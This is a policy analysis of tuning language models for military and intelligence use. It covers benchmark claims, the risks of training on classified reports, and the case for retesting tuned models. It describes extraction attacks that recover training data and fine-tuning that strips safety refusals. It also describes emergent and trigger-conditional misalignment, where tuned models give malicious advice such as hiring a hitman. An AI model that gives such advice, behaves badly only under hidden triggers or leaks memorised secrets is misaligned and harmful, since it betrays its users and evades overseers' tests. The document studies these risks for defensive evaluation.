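A model with search still computes its answer from its weights as well as the retrieved text, so Stackpole overstates what search can guarantee when he writes that the model "isn't allowed to answer from memory" and must first find the documents. The model can ignore a retrieved passage or cite it for something the passage doesn't contain. Citations are valuable because an analyst can open the document and catch the mistake. Stackpole also claims that curated training data limits the model's knowledge to what the agency wants, which can't be true of a model that a vendor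 has already trained on a vast amount of other text.

Developers' tests often leave out search. One sample question in *EdgeRunner 20B* is what a combat medic should do "according to ATP 4-25.12", an Army manual that anyone with a search tool would look up. When EdgeRunner AI compared its model with GPT-5, it gave GPT-5 only the questions, although the company's own product includes document search. The comparison therefore favours tuning on the kind of question where an agency would be least likely to rely on tuning.

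### What developers have reported

EdgeRunner AI adapted gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has released to the public. To create the training data, one language model summarised each military document, another wrote questions and answers from parts of the document, and a third approved, repaired or discarded them. This produced 1.6 million records. The company tested the adapted model on four hidden question sets, covering combat arms (180 questions), combat medicine (446), cyber operations (142) and general military knowledge (5,000). A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber questions from scratch. AI helped to produce the others, and three Army officers vetted them. A separate AI model graded the answers against reference answers.

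The company ran both models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, for 12 comparisons with GPT-5. EdgeRunner 20B won three, lost two and tied seven. The company describes this as matching or exceeding GPT-5 in all but two cases, but a tie here only means that the test found no clear difference. On the cyber questions at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5, with a standard error of 56 percentage points, so the test was too small to show that the two models are equally good.

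The result on general military knowledge is more reliable because the test set is much larger. EdgeRunner 20B made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium effort and about 5% more at low effort, which is impressive for a model that runs on a laptop. But the company published only relative errors, so a reader can't tell whether 5% fewer errors means 95 mistakes instead of 100 or 950 instead of 1,000. It also gave no scores for OpenAI's untuned gpt-oss-20b on the military questions, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the performance came from the tuning.

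The two other main projects do allow that comparison. At the Army's Research and Analysis Center, Ruiz and Sell built three generations of a model called TRACLM. For the third, they used an AI model to turn more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications into about 500,000 questions and answers, and added 300,000 general ones. They tested it partly on 577 multiple-choice questions from West Point and the Army's staff college. The table compares their result with the others. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except on Salute-LLM's open questions, which a judge scored out of 100.

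| Tuned model and test | Who scored it | Comparable model without military tuning | Tuned model | Stronger or newer general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM-v3 (from Mistral 7B), 577 Army exam questions | Answer key | 60.8 (Mistral's own chat version) | 69.9 | 72.9 (Llama 3 8B) |
| Salute-LLM (from Qwen3-8B-Base), 973 multiple-choice questions | Answer key | 77.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 86.0 | 92.2 (GPT-5) |
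| Salute-LLM, 2,638 open questions | AI judge | 55.2 (Qwen3-8B) | 64.5 | 72.3 (GPT-5) |
| EdgeRunner 20B (from gpt-oss-20b), 5,000 open questions | AI judge | No figure | 5.4% fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium effort | GPT-5 |

Tuning added about nine points in the three rows that allow a comparison. The gain also shows in the answers. Ruiz and Sell asked TRACLM-v3 and a similar general model about supplying a brigade with "Class III and Class V". TRACLM-v3 correctly read these as fuel and ammunition, while the general model took Class V to mean repair parts, an error that would have led an officer to send parts to a unit that needed ammunition.

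All three teams, however, designed their own tests and drew questions from the same kinds of official text that they had trained on. They took reasonable precautions. Park and colleagues kept the source passages for their test out of the training data, and had five practitioners from a defence company check 400 of the questions. EdgeRunner AI searched for near-identical questions and removed them. These steps stop a model from simply memorising the answers, but the tests still measure familiarity with a body of documents more than skill at an analyst's job. Park and colleagues also used GPT-5 to decide which questions to keep, which may have biased the results the other way by raising GPT-5's own score.

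The choice of measure can exaggerate a gain. *Cognitively Layered Data Synthesis for Domain Adaptation of LLMs* (2026) reports that tuning Qwen3-8B for tracking objects in space raised its score on the paper's own test from about 21% to 52%. The score, BLEU-1, counts how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a model that has learned the phrasing of the reference answers can score well even if it gets the orbit wrong. The tuned model also lost one to seven points on some general tests.

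An AI judge is better than counting words, provided someone has checked its grades. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tuned GPT-4o on a company's private security data, had senior security experts review the judge's decisions, and refined the judge's instructions over two rounds. The judge and the experts then agreed more than 95% of the time. EdgeRunner AI used its testing software's default instructions for the judge and reports no such check on its military questions.

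Outsiders may be able to verify little about an adapted model such as Defense Llama. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and AI software, built it on Meta's Llama 3 and announced it in November 2024. Officials were already trying it in several classified environments, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* describes supervised fine-tuning on data from the company's experts, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and a writing style that follows the US intelligence community's guidelines. The company tests these models on benchmarks it created. According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), the model is restricted to controlled government environments, so only a government customer could test it independently.

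### Whether a tuned model keeps its lead

The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) concludes that tuned models outperform general ones in their own field "without exception". Its examples include GPT-2 and versions of BERT, small models that predate ChatGPT. It also compares tuned models with general-purpose equivalents, whereas an agency usually has to choose between a small model it has tuned and the best general model it can get on its network.

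The lead looks fragile against that competitor. Salute-LLM beat an untuned Qwen model nearly four times its size, but GPT-5 beat Salute-LLM by six points on multiple choice and eight on open questions, even though Park's team had not tuned GPT-5 for defence work. TRACLM-v3's lead on the Army exam disappeared when Ruiz and Sell compared it with Llama 3 8B, a newer general model of about the same size. Llama's three-point advantage is only 17 questions and may be chance, but even a tie would mean that a free general model had matched TRACLM-v3's entire nine-point gain. TRACLM-v3 kept its lead on three of the four other Army tests, but these test skills such as deciding whether one military sentence follows another, which officers have little use for.

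Large general models also do well on tasks harder than recalling doctrine. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026), faculty gave four commercial models the college's oral examination without its core course materials, and all four passed. Claude earned a mean grade of 3.98 out of 4, and ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini each around a B+, according to Small Wars Journal. The examiners asked follow-up questions, which made the test more demanding than multiple choice. But it covered public strategic knowledge, and doesn't show that a general model would understand an agency's private codes and procedures.

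Tuning may still be worthwhile, because an agency can tune the new general model as well and may recover the nine points from a higher starting score. The published comparisons of tuned and untuned models can't confirm this, because they cover only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and a much larger model may gain less. Scores on the Army exam rose from 31.5% to 57.7% to 69.9% over Ruiz and Sell's three model generations, but the team changed the base model, the data and the training method each time, so these results don't settle the question either.

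The case for tuning is stronger where no large model is available. A medic with a laptop and no network can't use GPT-5. Cost can also favour a small model. EdgeRunner AI estimated that GPT-5 would cost about $250 a year for a user who asked 25 simple questions per working day, but more than $6,000 if each request started a long, multi-step task. The company sells small models as an alternative, and its estimate leaves out the price of the laptop. In these settings, a tuned model has to outperform other small models rather than large ones, though Llama 3 8B was a small model too.

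The agency has to repeat the training at every upgrade to keep its gain. Training TRACLM-v3 took 26 hours on four graphics processors, or about 72 hours including the time to generate the questions. Finding settings that work takes longer. EdgeRunner AI carried out more than 40 runs and found that results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. In two otherwise similar runs, a rate ten times higher roughly doubled the errors on general military knowledge and more than quadrupled them on combat arms. Settings that suit one base model may not suit its successor.

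The Office could reuse its 5,000 examples, its test questions and its document index with a new model. It would have to replace the tuned weights or adapters and any preference pairs that corrected faults specific to the old model, then test the result and get it approved again. If that took four months and the vendor released a new model every six, analysts would spend most of their time using a tuned version of a model the vendor had already replaced.

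The Office should first test the new model without tuning, using good instructions and document search, on the same reports the Office used to judge the old, tuned model. If the new model does better, the Office can switch to it and then decide whether tuning it is worth the delay. If the old model is still better by a useful margin, the Office has evidence from its own work that the training is worth repeating.

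## Training on classified material

The Office of Maritime Analysis wants to train a model on 5,000 classified reports. The Office can lock or delete a report file, but training can copy the report's secrets into the model's weights, where nobody can reliably find or remove them.

### Reading and learning

Reading a classified report as input leaves a model's weights unchanged, while learning from the report through training changes them. A model has learned from the report if its answer to a question in a new session, with no documents or saved notes attached, could differ because the report was in its training data.

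When a chat tool saves notes and adds them to later questions, the model is only reading them, not training on them, because deleting the notes removes the information. But a model trained on another model's summaries of classified reports has learned from those reports, even though it never processed them. Training on analysts' rankings can also reveal sensitive information. If analysts consistently prefer summaries that play down a certain source, preference tuning can encode the Office's distrust of that source in the model.

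Supervised fine-tuning scores the model only on the analyst's summary, but this does little to protect the report, because a good summary contains the report's most important facts.

### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, citing a US defence official. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in an accredited data centre, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would have access to the data only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using classified data, the Pentagon would test how well the models performed on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

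The Decoder describes the report as the first known sign that makers of large language models might train on classified data. Anthropic has said that it fine-tuned Claude Gov for classified networks, but it has not said that it used classified text, so Claude Gov is not a clear earlier case.

Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that a model trained on classified material could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events the public doesn't know about. Document search could also supply reports of those events, but training has the advantage when the useful pattern is spread across thousands of reports, too many to fit into one prompt.

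As of early October 2026, no public report had shown that the training had begun, but much of the relevant paperwork is secret. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement for classified networks has a section headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", but the government redacted all of its text, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). "Refinement" could mean fine-tuning, but it could equally mean better instructions or filters. Another version of the contract defined these models as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this version was a draft and that it rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says no active contract contains it.

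Companies can also receive sensitive information without training models on it. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes how the 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI allowed the department to give them test datasets and briefings on military missions and threats. An engineer who attends such a briefing might then choose different training examples, even if every example is unclassified.

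### How much a model memorises

A model has memorised something from a report if it can produce information that it could not have worked out from general knowledge. For example, a model that completes "Our source in the harbour master's office is" with the right name has almost certainly memorised that name from a report. It could complete "The capital of France is" without having seen any particular document.

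One way to measure memorisation is to plant an invented secret in the training data. Carlini and colleagues (2019) did this in *The Secret Sharer*, using random sequences they called canaries. After training, they ranked the planted sequence against all the alternatives by the probability the model gave each one. If R is the number of possible sequences, then:

exposure = log₂ R − log₂ rank

A six-digit canary, a number planted in the training data, has a million possible values. If the model ranks the planted number first, its exposure is about 19.9 bits, the maximum. If the number ranks 500,000th, its exposure is 1 bit, which is typical of chance. The Pentagon could plant canaries in its trials on unclassified data to learn how much a training method makes a model memorise before risking a real secret.

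In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2022) instead gave models the opening of a passage from the training data and counted how often they continued it word for word. The rate rose with the size of the model, the number of times the passage appeared in the data, and the length of the opening. A model with 6 billion weights completed 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. The researchers deliberately included many repeated passages, so the rates for ordinary text would be much lower. For the Office, a description of a source pasted into 300 reports is therefore much more likely to be reproduced than one that appears once. Removing duplicate reports helps, but it doesn't catch the same fact in different words.

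A model may have memorised a great deal of its training data even if it doesn't reveal it in ordinary use. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and sometimes produced passages from its training data. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 of these passages for about $200. Ordinary questions had given little sign of this memorisation, so an agency can't conclude from a few refusals that classified training data can't be extracted.

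In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated the most a model could store. They trained models on random data, which contains no patterns to learn, so anything a model retained had to be memorised. The limit was about 3.6 bits per weight, which comes to 72 billion bits, or 9 gigabytes, for a model with 20 billion weights. That is a large extrapolation, because the biggest model they trained had about 1.5 billion weights. The figure also measures how much a model can store, not how much would leak. A commercial model has already used much of its capacity on other text, and a user can get at the contents only by asking questions.

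Even so, an adapter's limited capacity is unlikely to protect the Office. The Office's reports contain about 6.5 million tokens, or roughly 26 megabytes of plain text. A low-rank adapter with 0.39% as many weights as the 20-billion-weight model would have 78 million weights, which could store 35 megabytes at 3.6 bits each. Nobody has shown that adapters store text this efficiently, but an agency shouldn't assume that an adapter is too small to store its classified text.

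### Secrets that cross compartments

Agencies divide their most sensitive information into compartments, each with its own list of people who may see it. Suppose the Office has one compartment for reports from a dockworker it has recruited and another for intercepted messages between smugglers, and it trains a single model on both. An analyst cleared only for the intercepts asks who at the port might be willing to talk, and the model's output names the dockworker, based on reports the analyst isn't cleared to see.

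The analyst opened no forbidden file, so nothing unusual appears in the Office's access logs. If the model gives no source, the analyst may mistake the name for a reasonable guess and put it in a report that 200 people read. Even if the model only treats the dockworker's claims as unusually reliable, an alert reader could work out why.

Engadget reports that Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, gave the same warning about the Pentagon's plan. He thought the information was unlikely to reach the public because only the military would use the models, but that staff who shared a model could learn things they weren't cleared to know. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, calls the problem a catch-22 because a model with enough data to do its job holds too much information (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*).

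Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, says in the same article that compartmentalization "goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant knows all the agency's secrets. His company prepares documents for secure search systems, so he benefits from this argument. An agency could avoid this problem by letting only people cleared for every compartment use the model, but often too few people would qualify for it to be useful. If the Office had three compartments, each open to 40 of its 100 analysts, and the access lists were unrelated, only about six analysts could use the model.

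### Keeping compartments apart

The Office could instead train one adapter per compartment and load only those that match the user's clearances. An adapter that isn't loaded can't affect the answer, so this is strong protection as long as the software that selects the adapters works. For an analyst cleared for several compartments, the Office could add the adapters together, but they weren't trained to work in combination. The resulting model may behave oddly, and it may miss the connections between compartments that the analyst most needs to see. Training a separate adapter for every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten compartments have 1,023 combinations.

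Agencies already use document search with access rules as a remedy. In the systems that German describes, an Iraq analyst can search only the documents that analyst may see, and many systems erase the session afterwards. If the analyst asks about agents in China, the system finds nothing, provided that the model wasn't trained on the China files. The drawback is that the model doesn't learn the agency's habits or the patterns spread across its archive.

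Search also depends on correct labels. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an Air Force notice in August 2026 cited high error rates and frequent over-classification in the military's current process. A search tool will enforce labels even when they are wrong. Access rules for each document also don't control what a model infers from several documents together. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports an example from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom. A model with access to maintenance, supply and deployment records might predict which units will soon have trouble fighting, and that prediction would be more sensitive than any of the records used to make it.

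Differential privacy limits how much the trained model can depend on any one report. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ by one report, M the training procedure, and S any set of models that training might produce. The procedure must satisfy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In differential privacy, ε limits how much including any one report in the training data can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a tiny allowance for that limit failing. A smaller ε means a tighter limit. With ε = 1 and δ ignored, including a report can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. To enforce the limit, the developer caps how far each report can move the model's weights at each training step, then adds random noise.

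This guarantee suits hospital records, where each record usually concerns a different patient, better than intelligence reports. If the dockworker appears in ten reports, the limit for all ten together is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 times, which guarantees practically nothing. The Office could apply the guarantee to a whole compartment instead of a single report, but then the model would have to behave almost as if it had never seen the compartment, so training on it would achieve little. The noise also lowers the model's quality. When Google released VaultGemma, a model trained this way from scratch, in 2025, it estimated that private training produced models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Fine-tuning should lose less quality, because the base model has already learned language without the noise.

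Output screening is the cheapest but weakest remedy. A separate program checks each answer for protected names or passages before the user sees it. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito et al., 2023) found that blocking exact copies didn't stop a model from revealing the same text with small changes, such as different capitalization. The program also needs a list of what to block, which would put the agency's most sensitive names in one file. And if the program blocks an answer about the dockworker, the user learns that there is something to hide.

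For most agencies, it makes sense to train only on material that every intended user may read, and to make the rest available through document search. The Office could teach a model its house style from widely shared reports and keep material from both compartments out of the training data. There may be plenty of suitable material. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that in many cases most information isn't sensitive enough for a misclassification to be worrying. The Pentagon's plan makes sense only for tasks where measurements show that this arrangement doesn't work well enough.

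### What classification the weights carry

No public US rule appears to cover how an agency should classify a model it has trained on classified material, but the general rules give some guidance. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, defines information "regardless of its physical form or characteristics", which seems broad enough to include a file of model weights. It also requires people who restate classified information or generate it "in new form" to carry over the source's markings.

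Extraction tests can prove that a secret is in a model's weights, but not that the weights are free of secrets. It is reasonable in principle to argue that weights don't restate anything and that a model which has memorised nothing contains no secrets, but an agency can't show that this applies to a particular model. The safe course is to give the weights the highest level of any training document and the restrictions of every compartment involved. One top secret report among 5,000 would then keep the model off the secret network, so the Office should sort its reports before training.

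The weights could even require a higher classification level than any of their sources. The executive order allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal something new that meets the standard for classification. A model trained on thousands of supply records might be such a compilation.

### Who owns the weights, and whether they can go back

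The department's ownership of the training data doesn't settle who owns the weights. Its August 2025 guide to intellectual property in AI programmes counts weights as "model data" and advises programmes that will retrain a model to plan how they will secure rights to the weights. Trope, who analyses the guide from a contractor's point of view in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, objects that it doesn't specify who will do the retraining. It could be the vendor, the department or one of the vendor's competitors, and many vendors would refuse to give a competitor their weights.

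The parties also can't rely on standard contract terms, so they have to negotiate ownership themselves. The recent deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law, and these fall outside the main federal rulebook for contracts. One natural division is for the vendor to own the base model and the agency to own the adapter. But the agency can't run the adapter if its licence for the base model ends.

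The dispute with Anthropic showed the risk of depending on one model. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to do so and now wants several. If the department had trained Claude on classified data, it would have had to repeat the work on another company's model after breaking with Anthropic. Training several models from the start would reduce this dependence, but it would also create more sets of secret weights to guard.

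The agency probably can't move the tuned weights to the vendor's unclassified computers. An official would first have to declassify them, and nobody knows how to inspect billions of numbers for secrets. Subtracting the original weights doesn't help, because the difference is what the classified training added. The vendor doesn't need the base model back, since the agency trained only a copy. The vendor could learn from unclassified findings, such as which training settings worked, if a reviewer approved their release. Cleared vendor staff could also work on the tuned model inside the government's facility.

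Sharing models with allies raises the same problem. The department's guide lists transferring systems to coalition partners as a possible aim of an AI programme, but the department could not give them a model trained on reports that only Americans may read.

### When an agency recalls a document

An agency may withdraw a report because it was wrong, because someone put it on the wrong network, or because its contents have moved to a stricter compartment. Deleting the report is enough for document search, but a model tuned on it has to be retrained from a copy of the weights saved before it was trained on the report. The Office should therefore keep the base model untouched and record which reports went into each adapter, so that withdrawing a report affects only one adapter.

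Researchers have tried to make models forget particular material without full retraining, a technique called unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that this can hide information without removing it. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their general abilities kept about 21% of the material they were meant to forget. Compressing the weights to four bits each raised the figure to 83%. A host that compressed a model to fit a smaller machine could accidentally restore secrets the model was meant to forget.

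Recalls may also become more frequent. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI tools for classifying documents, to start small within six months. Lawrence reports that if the pilot succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. Faster corrections would help document search, which can apply a new label at once, but a tuned model would be out of date until the agency retrained it. There appears to be no public rule on how soon an agency must retrain a model, or whether analysts may keep using it in the meantime.

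## Why a fine-tuned model must be tested again

When the Office of Maritime Analysis trains a model on its old reports, it creates weights that nobody has tested. So does a vendor that retrains its commercial model for government customers. Repeating every safety test on a classified network is slow, so both have a reason to rely on the tests of the commercial release. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

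1. The commercial release passed its safety tests.
2. Tuning changed the model only a little.
3. So the tuned version would pass as well.

The second premise is ambiguous. Tuning that uses few examples, changes few weights and takes little computing time can still change the model's behaviour a great deal. Even a small change in behaviour may be too large. Suppose the Office accepts a failure rate of up to 0.5% and the release failed 0.4% of the time. The tuned version passes only if tuning added no more than 0.1 percentage points, and the Office must test it to find out.

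### A few examples can undo safety training

The classic evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI or Meta prohibited, and gave them to two models before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers that scored 5.

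| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| 10 harmless conversations with an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 0 | 87.3 | 0 | 68.2 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions and answers) | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions and answers) | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

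The first row shows that a small amount of training can weaken a model's refusals. Tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and Llama's weights were adjusted only five times. The last two rows are more relevant to the Office, because an agency is unlikely to train on harmful answers by accident. Training on Alpaca or Dolly also weakened refusals, though neither dataset was designed to do so.

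Safety generally fell further when training used larger adjustments to the weights or smaller batches of examples. Malware and fraud were among the categories where it fell most, so an average over all 11 would understate the problem there. GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rates differ between rows because each dataset came with its own standing instructions, so a fair comparison of two versions has to use the same instructions for both.

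These models are now several generations old, but researchers still consider the problem unsolved. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposed explanations. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that has learned to start every answer helpfully may never refuse. Another is that refusals depend on a small share of the weights, which later training can easily disturb.

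The choice of harmless training examples matters too. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal calculations, and found that training on them weakened safety. Training on the Office's reports about how smugglers pack explosives could well have the same effect, even though summarising those reports is legitimate.

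### Narrow training can change unrelated behaviour

Tuning can also change what a model does when nobody asks for anything harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (released in February 2025 and later published in *Nature*), Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

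It also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When a user said she was tired of her husband, for example, it suggested hiring a hitman. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. On a set of questions they chose to reveal it, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or deceptive in ways its developers had not intended. That rate is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. Among the fine-tuned models, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

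These models usually still refused openly harmful requests, which is the most worrying result for an agency. If the Office repeated only the vendor's refusal tests, it could pass a model that gave its analysts malicious advice.

Other researchers have since found the effect with different data and models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The model's score on a test of honesty under pressure fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a single rank-1 adapter can cause the effect. For the matrix of 67 million numbers described earlier, such an adapter would have 16,384 numbers, about 0.02% as many. The models in these studies are older than the ones vendors now sell,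 but newer models are not obviously safer, because Betley and colleagues found a stronger effect in the more capable models they tested.

The cause is still uncertain. One hypothesis is that many kinds of harmful behaviour share the same internal features, so training a model to write insecure code also strengthens features that produce cruel advice. Betley and colleagues cite a study that found one such feature, a "toxic persona". Misalignment also appeared when they fine-tuned a pretrained model with no safety training, so it cannot be just a side effect of that training.

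Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. This might eventually help an agency choose its test questions. They also tried different learning schedules, but found none that left the model better aligned without making it worse at the narrow task.

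### Lost skills and wider compliance

The loss for supervised fine-tuning doesn't penalize a model for losing skills that the new examples don't use, so tuning it for one task can make it worse at others, as happened with the model for tracking objects in space.

FitzGerald and colleagues measured similar losses when they reduced refusals in EdgeRunner 20B. They edited the weights directly instead of training them, so the exact losses may not apply to fine-tuning. In their first result, the model answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 3.0%. Its scores on other military tests fell by 2% on average, but its score on a general test of truthfulness fell by 13%. When they raised the answer rate to 93%, the military scores fell by 14% on average, with a 4% loss on cyber questions and a 24% loss on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft. An agency that looked only at the average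 could send the model to an aircraft maintenance unit without seeing that the loss on C-130 questions was among the largest.

They also tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 12B modified to refuse less often. Its output probabilities differed only slightly from the original's on a standard measure, but it scored 12.3% lower on average on general tests. A small change on that measure therefore does not guarantee that a model has kept its skills.

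Training a model to refuse less on one subject can make it refuse less on others. Earlier research cited by Betley and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's internal activity could control whether the model refused. If refusals about weapons and fraud both depend on that direction, training that weakens it for one will tend to weaken it for the other.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes this spillover in Claude Gov. The main Claude Gov model is a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, "lightly fine-tuned" to refuse less in classified government settings. In Anthropic's tests, it cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse. These included some tasks that Anthropic had not meant it to stop refusing, and the company says the new behaviour may have generalised. The report gives no rates, so readers can't tell how large the spillover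 was.

The same report describes a version of Claude Opus that Anthropic trained to refuse almost nothing, for its own safety tests. (The report calls it Opus 4.5 in one place and Opus 4.6 in another.) This model rarely refused even when its standing instructions told it to. It was also much more permissive when grading other models' responses to harmful requests. An agency that tuned a model this heavily could not count on written instructions to restore the refusals it wanted to keep, and should not have the model grade its own safety tests.

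### When side effects stay small

A defender of the carry-over argument could fairly reply that most of these experiments used bad training data. Betley and colleagues found no similar misalignment in models trained similarly on secure code. Models they tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly malicious. Claude Gov's tuning resembles this compliance tuning more than training on insecure code. In Anthropic's results, too, cooperation with misuse rose while measures of deception and sabotage changed little or not at all.

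The Office's summaries contain no deliberate sabotage either, though they may contain mistakes, such as ship owners that analysts added from memory. Betley and colleagues mention a study in which training on incorrect material written by people caused broad misalignment, but the models also tended to become incoherent. A tester would probably notice incoherence more easily than fluent, malicious advice.

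Developers can also reduce the side effects of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of proper refusals into the Alpaca data. Adding 500 of them lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 did no better.

Another method, inoculation prompting, puts a sentence such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every bad training example. The model learns to associate the bad behaviour with that sentence, which the developer leaves out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this greatly reduced emergent misalignment on several datasets while preserving what the model had learned about the narrow task. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the protection earlier in training. In one comparison, this reduced misaligned answers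 outside the training subject from 41% to 17%.

Some of these methods hide the problem from ordinary tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. But when the questions included an instruction to format the answer as Python code, as in the training data, the rates reached 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with only 20% insecure code.

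In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In models trained on insecure code, further training on as many as 10,000 good conversations did not fully remove the misalignment. After inoculation prompting, sentences that resembled the training prompt could also trigger misalignment, even if they meant the opposite.

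These experiments were small and artificial, and the methods still reduced misbehaviour overall. The Office should test the tuned model both on general questions and on questions that look like its training data, with the same headings, jargon and source grades. Otherwise, a model that behaves badly only on maritime reports could pass every test and then fail at the work it was tuned for.

Fine-tuning therefore does not always cause side effects, but they are hard to predict from the training data. The reply shows that the second premise is sometimes true, but an agency needs to test the tuned model to know whether it is true in that case.

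### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

The most useful retest gives the commercial release and the tuned version the same prompts and records which ones each version fails. For example, if the Office tries 1,000 prompts, the commercial release might fail 2 and the tuned version might fail 9 different ones.

| | Tuned version passes | Tuned version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Release passes** | 989 | 9 |
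| **Release fails** | 2 | 0 |

The tuned version failed more than four times as often, but the numbers are small enough for chance to be a possible explanation. An exact McNemar test measures this. It ignores the 989 prompts that both versions passed, because they don't favour either version, and looks only at the 11 on which the versions differed. If tuning had made neither version more likely to fail, each of these 11 failures would be equally likely to belong to either version, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2, in either direction, is:

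p = 2 × (1 + 11 + 55) / 2¹¹ = 134 / 2,048 ≈ 0.065

The three numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one or two heads in 11 tosses. Researchers conventionally treat a p below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference, so this result falls just short. If the Office had decided in advance to test only whether the tuned version was worse, p would be 0.033, but it can't choose that test after seeing the results.

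Reporting no difference and approving the model would be a serious mistake, because the test results are also consistent with the tuned version having a failure rate one percentage point higher. If the Office produced 10,000 summaries a month, that would mean 100 extra failures a month.

The Office also needs the result for each prompt, not just the totals. If the tuned version had failed both of the prompts that the release failed, plus seven others, the totals would still be 2 and 9, but p would be 0.016 because the versions would have differed on only those seven prompts. The Office can't distinguish these cases if a vendor publishes only the two totals.

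A larger test would be more likely to detect the difference. If the true failure rates were 0.2% and 0.9%, with no failures in common, a test of 1,000 prompts would give a p below 0.05 a little less than half the time, and a test of 2,000 would do so just over 80% of the time. At 2,000 prompts, a result of 4 failures against 18, the same proportions as before, would give a p of about 0.004. The Office would need roughly 12,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a smaller rise, from 0.2% to 0.4%.

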